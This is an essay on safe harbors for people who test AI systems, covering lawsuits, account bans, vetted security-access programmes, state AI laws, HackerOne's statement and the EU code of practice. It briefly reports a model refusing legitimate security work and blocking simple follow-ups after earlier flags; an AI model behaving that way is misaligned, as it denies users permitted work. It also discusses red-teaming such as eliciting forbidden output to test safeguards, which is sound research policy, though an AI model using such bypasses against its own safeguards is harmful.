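A company can discourage research even with a lawsuit it loses. In a 2023 survey by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, researchers reported cancelling, pausing or changing more than 100 studies of X, and most respondents feared legal action. X had also begun charging high prices for its data, so the lawsuit cannot explain all these decisions.

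AI researchers have adapted in less visible ways. Longpre and colleagues report that many wait until someone else has tried a kind of test, then copy it closely. Some may choose milder tests, such as studying text rather than images.

### Why companies restrict testing

Morgan Reed's objection that a company cannot tell a tester from a criminal also applies to requests for working attack code. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application page for its security programme, warns that attackers may exploit the same tools that defenders use. Anthropic acknowledges that many security professionals do legitimate work that overlaps with what it blocks.

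Companies also have legal duties and users to protect. Longpre and colleagues accept that in some places, knowingly generating certain images is illegal even for a tester. A company that promised to overlook such requests could be helping people commit a crime.

These arguments are strongest when the output itself can do harm, as attack code can. They are weaker for tests of bias, since sending a hiring chatbot a hundred invented applications endangers nobody. They also do not explain why Boucher lost his account only after a journalist had publicised the flaw. The company may not have noticed his tests until then, but it never told him why it banned him.

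Companies can also block individual requests without closing an account, which is less drastic than a ban but can stop the same work. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's Claude was refusing legitimate security work. Tim Becker, who was developing exploits, got the same error each time he tried to resume a session. If Claude's filters flagged something earlier in a conversation, they could block even a simple follow-up, so researchers had to start again.

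### Pressure from state AI laws

*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* counts four American states that had each passed a law on the most powerful AI models by August 2026: California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, says the first three laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The laws regulate only large developers, but Disclose.io, which published the count, expects them to affect testers indirectly. Developers must plan for catastrophic risks, which in most of these laws include cyberattacks. The usual threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and no ordinary security test comes near that. But a developer cannot tell in advance which request might lead to a disaster, so it may restrict the general abilities an attacker would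 need. This gives it another reason to refuse ambiguous requests, and most of the bills give it no reason to check whether the user has permission to run the test. Connecticut's law differs because it counts only unauthorised access as a cyberattack.

Disclose.io calls this an inference, and the companies could plausibly have tightened their filters because their models got better at hacking, which would be enough reason without any new law. The companies were already refusing requests for help with hacking before legislators drafted these bills, and their models have since become much better at it. In September 2026, OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" for hacking ability, the first model to reach that level on the company's own scale, according to *Policy Pulse*. California's law also excludes harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, according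 to a California State Assembly analysis. The law therefore gives developers little reason to refuse textbook questions.

A Michigan bill would create more pressure because it covers any sufficiently destructive cyberattack "assisted by" a model, while California's law covers only those that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

### Vetted access for security work

The laboratories' filters block some security researchers, so the laboratories relax them for people they have checked. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three levels since October. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, which covers defensive work such as analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities. They must show government identification and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

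Only organisations can apply for the second level, which covers exploit development and authorised attacks on networks. A testing firm needs evidence of its standing, such as a professional accreditation or a recent credit for a CVE entry. A small firm without such evidence can instead submit several documents, including proof that it has been registered for at least a year and that at least two of its testers hold security certificates. The third level is for work on systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

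Anthropic also considers an applicant's legal environment and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Members normally have to let the company keep their data so that it can watch for misuse.

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, is similar. Individuals can apply for its lower level, Blue, if they have a paid plan, prove their identity and use a physical security key. Only organisations can apply for the higher level, Red. Blue does not relax the filters on GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest public model, so a researcher working alone gets the same refusals as any other user. Google offers a specialised security model only to "trusted defenders".

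*Policy Pulse* complained in September that such lists shut out independent researchers and volunteers. This is only partly true of OpenAI and Anthropic, since both accept individuals at the lowest level. Nonprofits and open-source maintainers can also apply to OpenAI for subsidised access through *Apply for Daybreak access credits*. But the criticism is fair for the higher levels, where independent researchers could do the work that the ordinary filters are most likely to block.

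Daybreak also limits members to testing systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test, so Ian Carroll and Sam Curry could not have used it on McDonald's hiring chatbot. Anthropic's more flexible programme lets members look for flaws independently and report them through coordinated disclosure.

Both programmes are for people who use AI to secure other systems. Someone testing whether the model itself is biased or produces false information has to work under the ordinary terms.

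## Proposals for a safe harbor for AI testing

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to give people who test their systems in good faith a legal safe harbor, which is a promise not to sue them, and a technical safe harbor, which is a promise not to close their accounts. Later proposals mostly build on theirs, but they differ in whom they bind and which testers they protect.

### What each side would promise

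A company that adopted the legal safe harbor would promise not to sue, or threaten to sue, anyone whose research followed its published rules. It would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any terms of service that forbade the tests. If someone else sued the tester, the company would say publicly that the tester had acted in good faith.

The promise about accounts is weaker, because the company would commit only to "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise testers. It would run a research programme with independent reviewers judging the applications. It would also hear appeals from testers whose accounts it had restricted, and restore any account it had closed over good-faith research. It could not block a study on the grounds that the results might hurt its interests. In a post for the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at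 Columbia University, Longpre and seven co-authors extend this protection to limits on how many requests a user can send.

Testers could look for any flaw, including output that the company's own rules forbid. For instance, they could try to make a chatbot produce hate speech to see whether its safeguards work. In return, they would have to promptly report what they found and usually keep the details confidential for 90 days. They would also have to test only the systems the company had listed and avoid disrupting the service for other users.

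A tester who came across other people's private data would have to stop, report it immediately and delete every copy. This rule would probably have required Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, who opened a handful of McDonald's job applications, to stop at the first one.

### Who would judge good faith

Longpre and colleagues widen the Justice Department's definition of good-faith security research to cover any unwanted behaviour of an AI system. Above all, they argue that the company should not be the only judge of whether a tester meets the definition. If a company sued anyway, the tester would have to justify the research in court. They borrowed this approach from Abdo and colleagues, who had proposed protecting social media research based on how people behave rather than who they are. An artist like Reid Southen could therefore qualify on the same terms as a professor.

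Courts are too slow to settle disputes over testers' accounts, which a company can close in minutes. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let universities, public bodies or nonprofits vet testers in advance. Each would get its own access keys, give them to researchers it trusted, and answer for any misuse. The University of Michigan has acted as a similar go-between for research on Meta's user data. Longpre and colleagues propose starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government pilot that helps researchers get computing power.

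A company that did not want to share this control could instead offer a better appeals process. It would publish its criteria, answer within a set time and explain its decisions, and ideally outsiders would review those decisions. Researchers could then see whether the company was turning away its critics, and jointly pressure it.

These promises would cover only civil claims, because a company cannot waive criminal law. Where a test could be a crime, Longpre and colleagues want governments to tell testers clearly what they may do and, where appropriate, to protect them by statute.

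### Sending a flaw to everyone it affects

A safe harbor lets testers report a flaw but does not ensure that the right people hear about it. "In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough", a 2025 paper by Longpre, Ruth Appel of Stanford and 32 others, addresses that problem. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Longpre said that people who find a flaw usually either email the developer and hear nothing back or shame the developer on social media, and that neither reliably gets the flaw fixed.

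The paper proposes a standard flaw report, modelled on those for software, to help developers reproduce a problem and judge its urgency. Companies would protect people who file these reports from lawsuits and account bans. Ilona Cohen and Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, two of the paper's co-authors, recommend a "default to disclosure" in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*. They also want more companies to pay for reports of AI flaws, as many already do for security flaws.

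The most ambitious part is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass reports between companies and keep a public record of how developers responded. Models often share flaws. Nadine Farid Johnson notes in *Responsible AI Regulation Supporting Independent Researchers* that people who find flaws often tell only one developer, if they tell anyone. In April 2025 the team was building a prototype website for reports and discussing a pilot of the center with possible partners. The single form that Longpre, Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2026 serves part of the same purpose.

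A center like this would need good security. In October 2026 the leak of two CVE numbers was enough to disrupt the release of PHP's fixes, and a store of unfixed flaws in every major AI model would be far more useful to an attacker. The risk is smaller for reports of bias or false output, which the center could publish sooner.

### Commitments that companies can already adopt

In January 2026 HackerOne offered its customers a standard version of the legal promise. According to HackerOne (2026), organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and to take no legal action over it. They also exempt testers from some terms of service and support them if a third party sues. The promise covers only AI systems that the organisation owns or controls.

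HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* says the statement covers unintended output and ways to bypass a model's safeguards, so it probably covers bias too. An organisation should not decide alone that a tester acted in bad faith, and it may not withdraw protection from research already done. If the two sides disagree, HackerOne tells them to look to common practice in security research, but it names nobody to settle the dispute. The published commitments do not specifically mention closing accounts, although a tester who is exempt from a rule should not lose an account for breaking it.

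Adopting HackerOne's AI safe harbor statement does not change which systems people may test. A company could therefore display the AI badge on its HackerOne page while leaving its main chatbot out of the programme. HackerOne turns on its older statement, which covers ordinary security research, in every new programme, but each customer must opt in to the AI statement.

It is hard to tell who has adopted HackerOne's AI statement. The company's announcement named customers such as Anthropic, General Motors and the US Department of Defense, but did not say that any of them had adopted it. *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (Johnson, 2026) did not name an adopter either, and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control over research into their own systems. Some members of OpenAI's red-teaming network, for example, may work as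 little as five to ten hours a year.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further in limiting account bans but protects fewer testers. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

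The safety chapter applies to the most advanced models. It requires signatories to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, endanger the public, break EU law to access users' confidential data, or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the signatory's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days (about six weeks), roughly half the usual 90 days.

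However, each company chooses its own evaluators, although it must publish suitable criteria. It need not give access if a model is no riskier than one already accepted as safe. The access is also for studying "systemic" risks. The code names four that every signatory must consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Companies must also consider threats to fundamental rights, including discrimination, but they initially judge for themselves whether their models pose such a threat.

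### What legislators could require

Several companies have said privately that they will not change their policies until the government makes them, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024). The memo, published by the Federation of American Scientists, urged Congress to extend the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act to generative AI. That bill would protect people who study social media platforms. The memo also asked Congress to make AI companies share basic data with researchers.

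The proposal also recommended that the Defense Department widen its bug bounty for AI models, which covered only security flaws, to include unsafe behaviour. It included draft legal wording for the bounty but not for the safe harbor, so it is unclear whether the proposed law would stop a company from closing an account. A February 2025 brief from Stanford HAI, with several of the same authors, called a safe harbor a top priority for policymakers.

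The 2025 paper proposes that governments require AI developers to offer safe harbors. It also urges public bodies to favour externally evaluated systems when buying AI. A government can change its purchasing rules faster than Congress can pass a law, but those rules put pressure only on companies that want to sell to it.

No American state has enacted a safe harbor for AI testing. Connecticut came nearest with a law it enacted on 27 May 2026 (Hunton, *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law*). That law, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), defines a cyberattack as unauthorised access that also impairs data or a system. This definition excludes tests that the owner has permitted and uninvited tests that damage nothing.

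*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* recommends Connecticut's definition to other states but notes that it is not a safe harbor. The definition excludes permitted tests from the disasters that developers must plan for, but it does not prohibit a developer from treating such a test as misuse and refusing to help with it.

The act's protections for people who report AI dangers cover only the developers' own employees. A company may not punish a member of its safety staff for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The penalty is at most $1,000 per violation, a small sum for a large AI company, although a court can also order the company to stop. Another section requires companies that sell AI subscriptions to tell Connecticut customers in writing whether the company can cut off their access. A tester there should therefore know in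 advance that a ban is possible, but the act does nothing to prevent one.

| | Whom it binds | Which flaws it covers | What it protects against | Who decides whether a tester qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues' 2024 proposal | Companies that volunteer | Any unwanted behaviour of an AI system | Lawsuits and account bans | A court for lawsuits; ideally independent reviewers for accounts |
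| HackerOne's 2026 statement | Customers that adopt it | Security and other flaws in their own AI systems | Lawsuits | The company and the tester, by agreement |
| Klyman and colleagues' proposal to Congress | Generative AI platforms | Safety and trustworthiness problems | Lawsuits; unclear for accounts | Courts |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign | Systemic risks | Lawsuits and account bans | The company, which selects the evaluators |
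| Connecticut's 2026 act | Developers of the largest models | Catastrophic risks | Punishment by an employer | Nobody, since outside testers cannot qualify |

### A tester who finds biased housing advice

Suppose a tester asks a chatbot to help several hundred invented people find homes to rent. The people differ only in ethnicity, but the chatbot repeatedly steers the Black renters towards poorer districts. The company notices the unusual pattern of questions and closes the tester's account, but she wants to publish her findings.

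Under current US rules she is unlikely to face prosecution, because she used her own account and Justice Department policy rules out charges for merely breaking a public website's terms. The company could sue her for breach of contract, though AI companies have rarely sued testers. She can publish the answers she saved, but the company does not have to reply to her. If it disputes her results, she cannot run more tests, and she cannot check later whether it has fixed the problem. If she opens a second account after receiving a cease-and-desist letter, prosecutors may regard her access as unauthorised.

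If the company had adopted the 2024 proposal, it could not sue her and would owe her an appeal. She would probably get her account back, because a fair reviewer would see that she had used invented people, had not disrupted the service and had reported what she found. But she might have to keep the details to herself for 90 days. That delay makes sense for a security hole, which attackers could exploit, but they have no use for biased housing advice, and renters would keep receiving it in the meantime. The 2025 paper's additions would help more people, because the coordination center could alert other developers whose chatbots might give the same advice.

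HackerOne's statement would protect the researcher from a lawsuit only if the company was a HackerOne customer, had adopted the statement's AI version and had listed the chatbot for testing. She would have a good argument for getting her account back, but no independent body to appeal to. The law that Klyman and colleagues propose would apply even if the company had not volunteered to protect her, but it might also leave her without an account. The Defense Department's bounty would pay her only if the department was adopting the same model.

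The European code would help her if the company had already chosen her as an evaluator and accepted that discrimination was a systemic risk of its model. She could then keep her access and publish within about six weeks. As an ordinary customer, she has no protection under the code, nor does Connecticut's act protect her, because she does not work for the developer.

### Abusers and dangerous output

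A fraudster who loses an account could also claim to have been doing research. Longpre and colleagues reply that criminals ignore the present rules, which deter honest testers. For lawsuits, it is enough to judge testers afterwards by what they did, since a company loses little by finding out the facts before it sues.

A company that suspects fraud cannot wait so long to close an account, so vetting testers in advance would help. An access key from a university would serve as the identifying token that Morgan Reed, the app makers' representative, had asked about. The university would know who the tester was and could lose its own access if it vouched for a criminal.

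The drawback is that protection would again depend on who people are. Longpre and colleagues admit that companies might accept only a few partner organisations or exclude the more critical ones. Tim Boucher and Reid Southen, who both lost accounts after testing image generators, might not have found an organisation to vouch for them. Without one, they would have had to appeal after the ban had already interrupted their work.

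Some critics worry more about what testing produces than about who does it. A tester who gets a model to explain how to make a biological weapon has created a dangerous text, and publishing the method would let others do the same. Klyman and colleagues answer that testing adds no risk, because foreign adversaries will find the same flaws anyway. That claim is too broad, because although a hostile state might well find the method by itself, a less skilled lone attacker might learn of it only from the tester's report.

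The 2024 proposal partly addresses this problem by requiring testers to withhold details whose release would break the law. But many dangerous methods would be legal to publish, and after 90 days the tester could publish them even if the company had found no fix. The European code handles this case better because it allows a longer delay when publication would materially increase a systemic risk, though a company could abuse the exception to suppress an embarrassing report. A workable rule might vary the delay by type of flaw, with almost none for bias and a long one, subject to outside review, for flaws that let a system help with weapons.

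### The limits of a company's promise

A company can take back a promise it made voluntarily. Voatz, the voting-app maker, narrowed its promise to testers after news broke that the FBI was investigating a student. HackerOne has tried to prevent this by requiring customers to ask before they switch off the AI statement and by keeping research already covered under protection. But a customer can still end the protection for future tests, so someone planning a year-long study cannot count on it for the whole study.

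Companies would find it harder to abandon the European code, because they would then have to prove another way that they complied with the AI Act. A statute would bind them even more firmly. But voluntary promises can come much sooner, and companies sometimes respond to polite pressure, as OpenAI did when it read a draft of the 2024 proposal.

Even if a company keeps its promise not to act against testers, that promise does not bind anyone else. Many businesses build their chatbots on another company's model. A letting agency that did this could authorise tests of its chatbot, but the model's developer could still enforce its own terms. A film studio could likewise take legal action against a tester who had made an image generator copy the studio's characters. Under the 2024 proposal, the generator's maker would only state publicly that the tester had acted in good faith.

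A company also cannot bind prosecutors. Ilona Cohen told Johnson that the Justice Department's policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", and HackerOne has asked the department for guidance on how it treats AI. A company's consent should still help a tester under the CFAA, but it would help less with laws on illegal images, where the owner's consent is irrelevant.

No safe harbor would cover everything researchers fear. In a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said some worry about their chances of getting a job at the companies they test. An employer can turn down an applicant without giving a reason, so a rule against this kind of retaliation would be very hard to enforce.

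### Protection without access or repairs

A safe harbor would mostly protect testing that people can already do with an ordinary account. It would not let them examine a model's internal workings, search its training data or study an unreleased version. Longpre and colleagues accept this, but they regard secure accounts as a precondition for any broader access. The European code shows that a company can provide secure accounts and broader access together, at least to a few people. Its signatories may not train their models on the evaluators' tests without permission, so a good test remains useful for the next version.

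Testers also need money, since running thousands of questions through a commercial model can be expensive. Some companies give researchers free credits, but they can stop when they dislike the results. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource could make researchers less dependent on any one company by distributing credits donated by companies, without letting the donors pick the recipients.

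The American proposals would protect the person who reports a flaw but not require anyone to fix it. The Disclosure Coordination Center would at least show the public which developers had ignored a report. Latvia's draft law would require fixes, but only for ordinary security flaws.

The European code contains a duty of this kind for AI. A signatory that judges a systemic risk unacceptable must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. But the signatory sets its own threshold for acceptable risk and applies it to its own model, so the model may stay on sale even after an evaluator proves that a danger exists.
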